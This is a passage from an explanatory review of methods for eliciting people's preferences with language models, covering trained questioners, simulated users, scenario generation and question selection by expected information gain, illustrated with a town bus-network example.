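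1. GPT-4 reads a person's description and a request, and writes an ideal reply for that person.
2. The questioner, which sees only the request, holds ten conversations of up to three questions each with a simulated user that has the description.
3. The original, untrained version of the questioner calculates how probable the ideal reply is after each conversation. The method keeps the conversation that makes it most probable.
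4. The original model trains on the questions from the best conversations and on the replies that the current questioner gives after them.

If Ana were one of these people and asked which bus plan would suit her, the ideal reply would mention her local route and that she changes buses on the main road. Asking her where she changes buses would make that reply more likely, but asking about her favourite newspaper would not.

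After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's in 72% of comparisons. Models invented the users, played them, wrote the ideal replies and judged the results, with no human participants. The win rate depended on which model played the user. It was 65% with a smaller model in that role and peaked at 62% with another.

Most of the improvement behind the 72% win rate seems to have come from learning to use the answers rather than from better questions. When Andukuri and colleagues had the original model write replies based on the trained model's conversations, its win rate rose to just 57% after two rounds of training and fell back to 50% after the third. Conversations with the wrong person also made the ideal reply more probable as training went on, though less so than conversations with the right person, so some of what the model learned to draw out was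 useful for almost anyone.

Step 4 was essential. When trained only on questions, the model lost the ability to reply and kept asking questions, so its win rate fell. When trained on GPT-4's ideal replies, which contained details that had never come up in conversation, it learned to make up such details and did no better than the original model.

Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, started with complete profiles of people's film preferences, which a language model had written from their ratings on MovieLens, a film recommendation dataset. Another model sorted each profile from general to specific and wrote questions that would reveal its contents. The method then deleted the answers one by one, starting with the most specific. In one example, it first removed a limited interest in animated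 musicals, then favourite directors, then humour, and so on, ending with preferred genres.

Each deletion produces a training example that pairs a partly empty profile with the question that would restore the missing piece. Trained on these examples in reverse order, a model learns to start with genre and move towards details. To test it, Montazeralghaem and colleagues let it ask a simulated user, rather than a person, up to ten questions and compared the profile it assembled with the original. On two measures of how much wording the texts share, scores rose from 0.40 to 0.68 (ROUGE) and from 0.28 to 0.49 (BLEU).

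This signal rewards a model for recovering what is already in the profile. If a question is about something the profile omits, the test records "No Preference" and the question earns no reward. If Ana's profile listed only frequency, coverage and fares, a question about timed connections would earn nothing, although it might be the most valuable one to ask. The score also treats every piece of the profile as worth recovering, whether or not it would affect a decision, a problem that Chajewska and colleagues' value of information avoids.

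More recent research has used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a higher reward. *RPS* (2026) trains a language model to choose a prompt before each question. The reward is how much closer the answer brings the system's estimate to the true information about the user, scaled relative to the previous round so that a late question can still earn something when little is left to find out. But training requires the true information in advance, and if the agency already had that for Ana, it would not need to interview her.

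Human ratings are another possible source of reward. *IntelliAsk* (2026) uses them to train a model to ask critical questions about research papers, which is a different task from finding out what people want. Training the model to imitate good questions had not improved it, so the researchers turned to reinforcement learning. They trained a reward model on people's ratings of a sample of questions, because existing language models predicted those ratings poorly. The agency could likewise ask riders which questions helped them explain what they wanted, although a question that riders like may not improve the predictions.

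In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Qiu, Sha and colleagues train a language model in a related skill, learning from the answers. The model learns to imitate the predictions of a statistical model that correctly updates its probabilities after each new piece of information. This improved the language model's recommendations, including on tasks it was not trained on. Such training could help a questioner draw the right conclusion from Ana's answer, but it does not teach it what to ask her.

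### Simulated users

Training a questioner takes more conversations than people could reasonably provide. In STaR-GATE, one round covers 250 requests and 50 invented people, with ten conversations for each combination, or 125,000 in total. At two minutes per conversation, human participants would need more than 4,000 hours. A simulated user can hold all these conversations, and because its preferences are written down, the method can check what the questioner found out.

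Li and colleagues tested whether simulated users could replace the people in their experiment. They gave GPT-4 short descriptions to act out, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons for the articles task, a follower of Kant's ethics for the question about stealing bread, and a formal rule for valid email addresses. The methods that worked best on simulated users generally also worked best on people for articles and email addresses, but not for bread. They suggest that one short description may not capture the subtleties of someone's moral reasoning. For example, a real participant may excuse a theft for a hungry family but condemn the same theft as revenge, whereas a follower of Kant's ethics has a theory to apply. The comparison covered at most four methods for bread and email addresses, so even the agreement on email addresses is limited evidence.

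Other research on moral judgments has been more encouraging. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) lists several studies in which language models matched people's responses, including one from 2023 on moral judgments. It adds that most such studies tried to reproduce how people behave in general, not how a particular person does. A model could match the average rider's view of coverage and still be a poor stand-in for Ana. Newer models have not clearly solved this. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) reports that Hu and colleagues tested 45 models and found that even strong ones did not reliably simulate groups of people.

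Simulated users are also too easy to interview. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that they were wordier and more uniformly polite than people in customer-service conversations. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 15.3% of people's. The simulated users also volunteered all the relevant information at the start and never became truly frustrated. Automated agents succeeded in up to 77.8% of conversations with simulated users and 63.6% of those with people. If a simulated Ana explains everything after the first question, even a poor questioner will seem good.

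Simulated people can also be too agreeable about their own preferences. *CustomerSim* (2026) found that simulated shoppers often accepted products that violated requirements in their own descriptions. Special training made this less common but did not eliminate it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulations with real purchases and found that the simulations failed to reproduce the way some customers gradually lost interest in buying. A simulated Ana who refuses to wait at her stop after ten at night might therefore accept a plan that makes her do so, and the questioner would wrongly conclude that her refusal was negotiable.

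Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how this affects training. They trained copies of a small language model to be general assistants rather than interviewers, and varied only the simulated user each copy practised with. One practised with a language model instructed to act like a user, and another with a model trained on what real people had typed to chatbots. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

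The assistant that practised with the role-playing model raised its training score with that model from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With real people, it won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant that practised with the model of real users won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained on role-play.

STaR-GATE also used a role-playing model as its simulated user, and its 72% came from comparisons without any people, so the same thing could have happened there. Giving the role-player a personality helped Suh and colleagues' assistants somewhat in an automated test. Switching to a larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, but switching to a larger model of real users did. Modeling real users requires records of real conversations, so an agency that wanted to train its own questioner this way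 would first have to interview many riders.

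## Generating hypothetical scenarios

The agency can control the scenarios that riders judge even if it doesn't train its own questioner. If a scenario sets three considerations against each other, or makes one plan look heartless, even a good predictor will draw the wrong conclusion from Ana's choice. A language model can write a scenario in seconds, so checking scenarios now takes longer than writing them.

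### Scenarios fixed by their designers

The Moral Machine, a well-known set of fixed scenarios, was an online platform that asked people what a self-driving car should do when someone would die either way. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw thirteen dilemmas with two options, such as staying on course or swerving. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* explains that the designers varied whether the characters were people or pets, how many there were, how old they were, whether pedestrians were obeying the law, and several other attributes. This let researchers estimate how much each attribute affected people's decisions.

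Many visitors stopped early, and when *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* kept only respondents who had answered all thirteen dilemmas and had taken part only once, 51,122 of 1.3 million remained. The data therefore contain much less information about individual people's priorities than the total of 40 million decisions suggests.

The format also limited what people could express. Awad and colleagues' results suggested that people want cars to spare women over men, the young over the old and the rich over the poor. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the original format had produced this apparent preference for unequal treatment. A visitor who thought the car should ignore a person's sex still had to choose between a man and a woman. If all such visitors had chosen at random,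 their answers would have cancelled out, but a forced choice records a slight leaning in the same way as a firm belief.

Other critics, cited in *Machine Ethics*, argue that the problem for self-driving cars is how to avoid killing anyone, rather than whom to kill. The dilemmas also assumed that the car knew exactly who was on the road and who would die. Awad and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, according to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*. Visitors also had no way to ask whether the car could have braked earlier.

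### From considerations to a written case

A language model can write different cases for each person, but someone still has to make the choices that the Moral Machine's designers made once for everybody. For the bus network, the work has five steps:

1. Name the considerations in conflict, such as coverage and low fares.
2. Set a level for each. In one plan, every outer neighbourhood keeps its route and a ride costs two dollars. In the other, the outer routes end and a ride costs one dollar.
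3. Write the case in words that Ana can picture.
4. Check that the text contains the intended levels and nothing else that could sway her.
5. Change one level, keep the rest, and write the case again.

Researchers have found considerations for their scenarios in different ways. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values. Language models then wrote requests to a chatbot in which a good reply would have to balance the two values in a pair. Models that reason at length before answering wrote harder requests that stayed closer to the chosen values. *D2VBench* (2026), a set of everyday dilemmas for testing language models, used one prompt to generate simple scenes related to a value, with the people in them, and another to turn a scene into a dilemma. The second prompt also generated the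 character's inner struggles and outside obstacles, such as social norms or lack of money. These details make a dilemma lifelike, but they also add considerations that the researchers did not set out to measure.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, asked experts instead. The researchers wanted to collect cases that show how an AI system should respond to people seeking legal advice, and started with 33 real or realistic questions, many from a Reddit forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of reply would be appropriate and which facts would affect their judgment. One question came from the owner of a mobile-game company who wanted a legal strategy. The experts wanted to know, among other things, where the company operated, whether children played its games, what its terms of service said and whether its advertisers also collected data.

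GPT-4 then wrote new versions of each question. Its prompt contained the original question, one of the experts' considerations and the number of versions to write. Asking for more versions made the differences between them smaller. If the consideration was fares, the fares in three versions of a bus scenario might be $1, $1.50 and $2. Crowd workers could then edit the text or change the settings to remove details that made no sense.

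The check has to cover which values a case involves as well as whether the case makes sense. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred the priorities of language models and doctors from their decisions on medical cases labelled with the values at stake. When physicians relabelled the cases, the ranking of values changed. The agency could also mislabel a case by recording it as coverage against fares when Ana reads it as a question about fairness to poor riders, and her answer would then change the wrong weight.

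### Four kinds of scenario

An *edge case* tests where a rule stops applying. If Ana says that every neighbourhood should have a bus, the questioner can ask about a neighbourhood of six houses. Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 directly for such cases, with one example in which someone is starving and the bread would otherwise go to waste.

A *trade-off pair* is a pairwise comparison in which each option is better on one consideration and worse on another. Ana can say that coverage and low fares both matter, but a trade-off pair makes her give up some of one for the other. Her choice shows which matters more to her at those particular amounts.

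A *minimal pair* is two scenarios that are identical except for one feature. If a person answers differently when asked about each separately, that feature is the likely reason. One of Li and colleagues' interviews about email addresses shows why this is useful. The participant rejected an address that had a dot and a plus sign in the name and ended in ".co.uk". They later accepted another address with a dot in the name, which ruled out the dot as the reason. But GPT-4 had changed several features at once, so the reason could still have been either the plus sign or the ending. Asking about the original address without the plus sign would have shown which it was.

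In a *conflict between stated values*, the questioner builds a scenario from values the person has already expressed. Suppose Ana has said that nobody should be cut off from the town and that poor riders must be able to afford the bus. The questioner can describe a budget that pays for the outer routes only if the agency ends its discount for low-income riders. Her answer may show which value she puts first, or that she meant one of them more narrowly than it sounded. She may also reject both plans and suggest raising the full fare.

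### Coverage against fares

Asked to set coverage against fares, a language model might write this:

> The town can keep a bus route in every neighbourhood and charge $2 a ride, or end the outer routes and charge $1. If the routes end, 81-year-old Rose will be left alone at a dark stop tonight after visiting her husband in hospital. Which plan do you prefer?

Ana's weights of 2 for coverage and 1 for low fares put the first plan one point ahead, so she would normally pick it about 73% of the time. If sympathy for Rose adds another point, the lead rises to 2 and Ana picks the first plan about 88% of the time. An analyst who knows only the fares and the routes would infer a coverage weight of 3 from those choices. The agency would then believe that Ana values full coverage three times as much as a one-dollar fare cut, when she actually values it twice as much.

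Rose's story also mixes coverage with safety and evening service. And nobody in the scenario suffers from the higher fare, although a cleaner who takes 40 rides a month would pay $40 more. A better version states the same facts for both plans:

> Plan A keeps a bus route in every neighbourhood. A ride costs $2.
>
> Plan B ends all the outer routes, including the one on your street. A ride costs $1.
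>
> Under both plans, buses run every 30 minutes and the last one leaves at 10 p.m. Which plan do you prefer, or are they about equally good?

Plain wording has a cost too. Some riders may not think about what losing a route means until they read about someone like Rose, and their answers to the plain version could understate how much they care. The agency can measure the effect by showing the story to a random half of its riders and comparing the two groups' choices. It can also turn what the story was about into a feature of its own, as in the third row of this table:

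| Kind of scenario | Plan A | Plan B | What Ana's answer helps to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off pair | All outer routes, $2 | No outer routes, $1 | Whether full coverage is worth a dollar a ride to her |
| Minimal pair with the top row | All outer routes, $2 | Only the route on Ana's street, $1 | Whether she wants to protect her own route or everyone's |
| Minimal pair with the top row | All outer routes, $2 | No outer routes, but a free taxi for anyone stranded at night, $1 | Whether she fears that people will be stranded |
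| Edge case | All outer routes, with a bus every three hours, $2 | No outer routes, $1 | Whether coverage still counts when buses are rare |
| Conflict between stated values | All outer routes, no discount for poor riders, $2 | No outer routes, half price for poor riders, $2 | Which of her two stated values gives way |

The half-hourly service and the 10 p.m. finish apply to both plans unless a row states otherwise. If Ana picks plan A in the top row and plan B in the second, the weight she seemed to give coverage was mostly weight for her own street. This difference would matter a great deal to a planner about to use that weight for the whole town.

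### What vignette surveys teach

Sociologists worked on the same problems long before language models existed. The American sociologist Peter Rossi developed the *factorial survey*, in which respondents judge short descriptions called vignettes. The researcher lists the vignettes' features and the possible levels of each, and a computer combines the levels at random. A high fare then appears about as often with wide coverage as with narrow coverage, so the researcher can separate the effects of fare and coverage.

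Suppose the agency uses three fares, three levels of coverage, two frequencies and three times for the last bus. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 possible plans and 1,431 pairs of plans. No rider could judge every pair, but each could judge ten, and the agency could divide the rest among many riders. The computer picks the levels, and the language model only has to put them into words, as GPT-4 does in Handa and colleagues' system.

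This division of labour matters because a model that rewrites a whole case tends to change more than it should. Feng and colleagues print three versions of the mobile-game question that should differ only in what the advertisers do with data. However, the company is described differently in each, as "popular", "successful" or "prominent". In one version, the owner also claims that the company clearly communicates its data sales in its terms of service, while in the other two the terms simply disclose them. The experts had named the terms of service as a separate consideration, so this version changed two considerations at once. All three versions also include specific questions about privacy law and user consent, which were not in the original.

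A fixed template in which only the levels change prevents most of this. If the agency wants more natural text, it can give each case to a reader who hasn't seen the intended levels and ask them to list every difference between the plans. The agency must then remove any difference that isn't in the design. Some stray details will remain, so it should also randomise which plan comes first and which plan gets which incidental wording, so that these details add noise without consistently favouring one side.

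A different problem with random combination is that many pairs contain no trade-off. In 594 of the 1,431 pairs above, or about 42%, one plan is at least as good as the other on every feature and better on at least one. If Ana prefers a cheaper, wider, more frequent and later service, the agency learns nothing about how she weighs those features. A program can find these pairs by comparing the levels, but one or two are worth keeping to check whether riders are paying attention.

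Some combinations are also implausible. A town with 18 buses cannot send one down every street every 15 minutes, and a rider who knows this may stop taking the questions seriously. Vignette researchers usually remove impossible combinations before the survey, but removing too many makes it hard to separate the effects of different features. If only the expensive plans have full coverage, the agency can't tell whether riders who avoid them dislike the fare or don't care about coverage. Sometimes it is better to keep the combination and explain it, for example by saying that a state grant would pay for the extra buses.

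Repetition wastes questions even when every case is sound. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* produced over 410,000 scenarios and checked their variety by comparing the texts numerically. This comparison identified a subset of 300,000 in which even the most similar scenarios drew different behaviour from the models. For Ana, varying the levels matters more than varying the wording. Ten stories about different passengers all repeat one question if the trade-off in each is a one-dollar fare cut against the same routes.

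Stereotypes are harder to catch because a stereotyped case can look natural. If the model makes every low-income rider a single mother and every opponent of the outer routes a businessman with a car, Ana's answers will partly reflect what she thinks of single mothers and businessmen. The Moral Machine varied its characters deliberately, which made it possible to estimate the effect of age or social status. The analyst can't make such an estimate when a model adds characters unasked, and there are few good measurements of how often models do this in elicitation.

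The agency could vary the characters at random or leave them out. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which asked language models to rank the claims of shareholders, employees, customers and others in business decisions, took the second approach. It kept its scenarios generic, worded them to favour no group and randomised the order of the groups. However, people who answer such bare scenarios may each fill in the missing details differently.

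Checking finished scenarios can't reveal the ones a model never wrote. The researchers had 410,000 scenarios left after removing refusals, which sensitive topics had often caused. A model that avoids such topics might never ask Ana about harassment at bus stops, even if that is why she won't wait there after ten at night. Riders could write some of the scenarios themselves, but researchers don't always give them the chance. According to *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of scenario methods, researchers most often build scenarios to gather people's needs and values, but when they do, they tend to use consultation, the least involved form of participation. Non-experts wrote the scenarios on their own in 20% of the works it covered, and together with experts in another 27%.

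### Searching for scenarios that matter to a stakeholder

*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches for the scenarios that matter most to a particular stakeholder, rather than treating every combination in a grid as equally worth asking about. It is meant for testing automated systems, such as a firefighting drone or software that allocates electricity, when simulations take so many resources that the tester can run only a few.

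SEED-SET learns two things in turn, each with a Gaussian process like the one in the housing study. One model predicts the measurable outcomes of a scenario, such as its cost. The other predicts how a stakeholder would judge those outcomes, based on pairwise comparisons. The search then picks the pair of scenarios with the highest total of three quantities:

value of testing a scenario = information about its outcomes + information about the stakeholder's judgments + predicted score with the stakeholder

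SEED-SET's two-part design is useful when a scenario has many settings but few outcomes. In the larger of two electricity networks, each scenario had 40 settings, which determined where small generators went and how they operated. The stakeholder's judgment depended on only four outcomes: cost, evenness of voltage, resilience and service to neglected areas. A single model that predicted judgments directly from settings failed on this network, while SEED-SET found scenarios that scored well.

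Parashar and colleagues also ran the search for stakeholders with different priorities. The best scenario for a stakeholder who cared mainly about neglected areas served those areas well at high cost, while the best one for a stakeholder who cared mainly about cost was cheap but served them poorly. Applied to buses, the same search might lead to networks with many outer routes for Ana and to cheap networks for a taxpayer who never takes the bus.

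However, GPT-4o, rather than people, played the stakeholders, following written instructions. In the main electricity test, it had to prefer scenarios that served neglected areas better, use cost to decide when two scenarios were close, and ignore everything else. The researchers then graded the search with a simple formula that approximated this rule. The results show that SEED-SET can find scenarios that fit a stated rule, but a real community advocate may not have such a rule. Scores barely changed when the researchers varied the prompt or the model. This suggests that language models apply such a rule consistently, but it isn't evidence that the rule describes any real person's preferences.

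A search can produce scenarios that differ substantially from real cases, as a comparison with travel data shows. Parashar and colleagues gave GPT-4o information about 12 people from a survey of journeys between Sydney and Melbourne and asked it which of two generated travellers would be more likely to fly. The travellers it picked resembled real air passengers in travel time and party size, but their average wait was 87% longer and their average income about 50% higher. The researchers attribute these differences to the simulator that generated the cases.

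Like the older algorithms, SEED-SET needs a complete list of what matters in advance. The third quantity is higher for scenarios the stakeholder is likely to favour, so the search is better suited to finding cases she cares about than to measuring her trade-offs. To learn what Ana would give up for coverage, the agency has to show her some plans she dislikes.

### Cases for writing rules

Scenarios can also help a group write rules, and several teams have used them to decide how AI systems should behave or how people may use AI. In a 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues propose a repository of cases intended to work like case law, in which judges follow earlier decisions on similar facts. For each case, crowd workers rate how appropriate and harmful five kinds of reply are, from a refusal to detailed legal advice. An AI system could then look up the judgments on similar cases when it handles a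 new one. The paper illustrates this process but does not test whether it improves an AI system's behaviour.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), whose author has since begun working with the team, describes the main argument for the approach. People who cannot agree on a principle, or on what it means, can often agree on what should happen in a particular case. For example, two councillors might never agree on what "fair access" requires but both want to keep the bus to the hospital.

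In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea in two university courses where students wrote rules on using generative AI. Students used the PolicyCraft software to post specific cases, vote on whether to allow each one, and revise the rules to match. One draft rule allowed AI for brainstorming if the ideas ultimately came from the students. A student added a case that they thought the rule would wrongly forbid. Most voters agreed that it should be allowed, and the software flagged the mismatch until someone reworded the rule.

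In the first course, 74% of the rules written with PolicyCraft won majority support, compared with 23% in a group whose software did not guide them in using cases. In the second course, the figures were 73% and 37%. But the second course's PolicyCraft group produced only 8 well-supported rules to the comparison group's 7, so the difference in percentages came mostly from the comparison group writing more unpopular rules. Outside raters found no significant difference in quality, and some thought the PolicyCraft rules were too long to keep track of.

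*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4.1 to generate hypothetical cases for online communities that are writing instructions for a chatbot. One module looks for a phrase in the instructions that is vague, too narrow or likely to have unwanted effects on the community. Another writes a message to expose the problem, and the chatbot replies to it. An evaluator discards the case if the reply does not show the problem, and a selector picks five of the remaining cases.

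Ninety people compared Botender's cases with ordinary test cases. On average, they agreed more strongly that Botender's cases revealed ways to improve the instructions (4.1 against 3.5) and that people might disagree about the chatbot's reply (3.9 against 3.2). They also rated Botender's sets of cases as more diverse and as covering more of the problems. But the raters were only guessing about disagreement, and the study did not check whether Botender's cases divided real communities more than ordinary ones.

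The agency could use the same method on a draft rule such as "serve every neighbourhood with enough demand". A detector would flag "enough demand", and a generator might describe a street where four people ride the bus every day, all to dialysis. If planners reading the rule disagreed about whether that street keeps its bus, the agency would know which words to change before asking Ana to vote on the rule.

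## Choosing the next question by expected information

A language model can write far more scenarios than Ana could answer, so the agency needs a way to choose which one she sees next. GATE leaves that choice to the model's judgment. The alternative is to calculate how much each question is expected to reduce the agency's uncertainty about her, then ask the one with the largest expected reduction. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits this measure to the statistician Lindley, who proposed it in 1956 for judging experiments.

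### Entropy and expected information gain

The calculation needs a number for uncertainty. The usual one is *entropy*, written H:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum covers every possibility, and p is the probability of each. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. Two equally likely possibilities, such as the outcomes of a fair coin toss, have an entropy of 1 bit. If one is 90% likely and the other 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if one is certain, the entropy is 0.

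Suppose the agency has two hypotheses about Ana, that she puts frequency first or that she puts coverage first, and considers them equally likely. Its uncertainty is then 1 bit. *Expected information gain* is that uncertainty minus the amount that will remain, on average, after she answers:

expected information gain = H(hypotheses now) − average H(hypotheses after the answer)

The average weights each possible answer by its probability. Suppose the questioner asks Ana to choose between plan A, with frequent buses, and plan B, with full coverage. A rider who puts frequency first would pick plan A with probability 0.9, and a rider who puts coverage first would do so with probability 0.1. If Ana picks A, the chance that she puts frequency first rises from 50% to 90%. If she picks B, it falls to 10%. Either answer reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53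 bits.

The same quantity has a second form, which is often easier to calculate:

expected information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer given the hypothesis)

The first term is how hard Ana's answer is to predict now. The second is how hard it would still be to predict if the agency already knew her priorities. Four questions show why both terms matter:

| Question | Chance of first option if frequency comes first | Chance of first option if coverage comes first | H(answer) | Average H(answer given the hypothesis) | Expected gain in bits |
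|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent buses or full coverage? | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Slightly more frequent buses or slightly wider coverage? | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Much more frequent buses or slightly wider coverage? | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Green buses or blue buses? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The question about colour yields no information, even though its answer is as unpredictable as possible. A questioner that looked only for unpredictable answers would ask it before the third question, which yields 0.15 bits. The second question is about the right trade-off, but so little is at stake that either kind of rider might choose either option. The agency would need at least 19 questions like it to learn as much as it expects to from the first question.

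These figures change with every answer. After Ana has picked plan A, asking the first question again has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits, because the agency is already 90% sure. If she picked B the second time, the agency would be back at even odds, so a single answer can increase uncertainty even though the expected gain is never negative. Even 0.21 bits is too high, because the calculation treats her second answer as new evidence, when she would probably just repeat her first.

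Ana might also not answer. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) allows for this by multiplying the expected gain by the chance of a response. If only half of riders would answer a 0.53-bit question, its expected gain falls to about 0.27 bits, so a 0.30-bit question that nearly everyone answers is the better choice.

### OPEN and its six steps

Handa and colleagues combined this calculation with a language model in a system called OPEN. The process has six steps:

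1. GPT-4 reads a description of the subject and lists ten features.
2. GPT-4 ranks the features by importance, and the ranking sets the *prior*, the system's beliefs about the weights before the person has answered anything.
3. An algorithm finds the pairwise comparison with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns the comparison into a readable question.
5. The statistical model updates its beliefs about the weights after the answer.
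6. A linear utility with those weights predicts the person's choices in new cases, using the Bradley-Terry rule.

The prior in step 2 centres every weight on zero, and a higher rank only widens the range of plausible values. If GPT-4 ranks politics first, politics could strongly attract or strongly repel this reader, with both equally likely under the prior.

Step 3 is manageable because Handa and colleagues limited each option to two of the ten features, which allows 45 options and 990 pairs of them. In preliminary tests, two features per option gave the best balance between the effort of answering and the information gained.

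The exact update in step 5 would take too much computation, so OPEN approximates it with a *particle filter*. The filter holds many complete sets of weights, which Handa and colleagues call personas, each a guess at what the person might be like. Suppose there are just three for Ana. The first has weights of 1 for frequency and 2 for coverage, the second has 2 and 1, and the third has 1 and 1. When she picks the coverage plan over the frequency plan, the Bradley-Terry rule gives that choice a probability of 0.73 under the first persona, 0.27 under the second and 0.50 under the third. Dividing each probability by their total gives the personas new shares of 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33.

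OPEN then fits a bell curve to the reweighted personas and draws a new set from it, so that a few personas don't end up with most of the weight. But a bell curve has only one peak. If the evidence suggested that Ana cared either almost entirely about frequency or almost entirely about coverage, the curve would put many of the new personas between the two, where her preferences were least likely to lie.

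### What OPEN's experiment found

The experiment copied the format of Li and colleagues' news task, except that participants finished by choosing between articles in 15 pairs. The pairs showed headlines and opening lines from the *New York Times*. Each of six combinations of questioner and predictor had 39 to 48 participants. The main score again rewarded speed as well as accuracy.

OPEN did best overall. When GPT-4 wrote the comparisons itself, using the same list of features, the statistical model's predictions were less accurate than with OPEN's questions. This supports calculating the information gain instead of asking a language model to write informative comparisons. GPT-4's wording also mattered. In a condition where participants had to interpret the strings of ones and zeros themselves, their answers led to much worse predictions, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

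The strongest baseline was GPT-4 asking open questions and making its own predictions. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions did far better than pairwise comparisons, including those OPEN had chosen. OPEN came out ahead only when its own statistical model made the predictions. Its lead over ordinary conversation therefore comes largely from how it used the answers, and an open question may still reveal more about a person's preferences than the best comparison. OPEN cannot process open answers, so the experiment could not test open questions with OPEN's statistical model.

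Participants also ranked the ten features by importance. Handa and colleagues converted these rankings into weights in two ways, one with even steps between ranks and one with steep steps, and used them to predict the same choices. The weights that OPEN had learned predicted the choices better. OPEN's own estimates also became less accurate when the researchers reduced them to a ranking, so the ranking format explains part of the gap. A ranking doesn't show how much two features differ in importance, or whether a reader avoids the lowest-ranked feature or is indifferent to it.

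All of this evidence comes from one subject, news articles, where a wrong prediction wastes a few seconds of a reader's time. It is an open question whether learned weights beat people's own rankings when the choice affects their neighbours. GPT-4 predicted worse than a simple statistical model, but its successors may not.

### Calculating information from a language model's own predictions

Like the older algorithms, OPEN needs a list of features in advance, but *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) works without one. Its hypotheses are pieces of text, and the language model supplies the probabilities. One hypothesis might describe Ana as a commuter who dreads missing her connection, and another might describe her as a pensioner who travels once a week but wants a stop nearby.

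The questioner prepares each question in this way:

1. The model reads the transcript and writes a varied set of hypotheses.
2. It checks each hypothesis against every earlier answer. The method throws out those that clash and treats the rest as equally likely.
3. The model proposes several multiple-choice questions.
4. For each question and each hypothesis, the model estimates the probability of every possible answer.
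5. The method puts these estimates into the second form of the formula and asks the question with the highest expected gain.

The questions are multiple-choice because the formula needs the probability of each possible answer, which is easy to get for four options and very hard for free text.

Earlier methods for language models mostly assumed that a hypothesis fully determines the answer. This makes the second term of the formula zero, so the questioner picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking about ice cream to learn someone's taste in films. The answer is hard to predict because people like different flavours, but it gives no information about their taste in films. The question about bus colours fails for the same reason.

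Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on Twenty Questions, the game in which a player has to identify something by asking yes-or-no questions. The targets were 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. On average, the method's success rate was 37.4 percentage points higher than that of a model simply prompted to ask an informative question. GPT-4o's results on animals help to separate the causes:

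| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals identified |
|---|---|
| Prompted to ask an informative question | 45% |
| Prompted to reason first, then ask | 62% |
| Picked from the method's candidate questions by its own judgment | 70% |
| Calculated only how hard the answer was to predict | 88% |
| Calculated the full expected information gain | 93% |
| Calculated the full gain, but did not check hypotheses against earlier answers | 25% |

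The last row is the most striking. GPT-4o often proposed animals that contradicted earlier answers, and it settled on a final guess too early. Both problems got worse as the game went on, and scoring questions carefully was useless when the hypotheses were wrong. A questioner would make a similar mistake in Ana's interview if it still assumed she was a driver after she had described her bus trip to work.

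Preferences are vaguer than facts such as whether an animal has stripes. In a second test, the questioner asked five multiple-choice questions about a person's taste in films and then recommended ten films. A language model played each of 200 people, based on written profiles, and rated the recommendations. The method's recommendations got higher ratings than those of a prompted model, but the lead was smaller than in Twenty Questions. Choosing questions only because their answers were hard to predict worked no better than prompting.

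Language models played the users in both tests. The method estimates how someone who fits a description would reply, and the simulated users also replied from descriptions, so its estimates should be unusually good. Choudhury and colleagues partly addressed this problem by having a different model play the user, and the method kept its advantage. A real person in Ana's position would still be harder to predict than a language model. The models tested date from 2024, and a newer one might need less help choosing questions.

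The same approach works with other kinds of hypothesis. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), a shopping assistant treats each product, such as one brand of shampoo, as a hypothesis about what the customer wants. A language model estimates how a customer who preferred a given product would answer each question. Choosing questions by information gain made the assistant more likely to find the preferred product.

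### Turning an interview into a starting point

A good prior saves questions, and an obvious way to get one is to let a language model talk with the person first. Eichelbeck and colleagues tried this in their study of rented housing, published at ICLR in 2026. After the interview, the system generated five artificial comparisons from the starting weights and then asked 25 real ones, which preferential Bayesian optimisation chose without using information gain. The researchers compared three sources of starting weights:

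| Starting weights | Share of pairs ranked correctly at the end |
|---|---|
| Numbers that the language model stated after the interview | 48.8% |
| One fixed set of weights for everybody | 60.5% |
| Random draws, with a wider range for features the model had ranked higher | 61.3% |

A coin toss would get 50%, so the model's stated numbers were useless as a starting point, and 25 further answers did not make up for this. The random draws gave 25% better accuracy than the stated numbers, but were less than one percentage point better than the fixed weights, which required no interview. That last difference is well within the margin of error.

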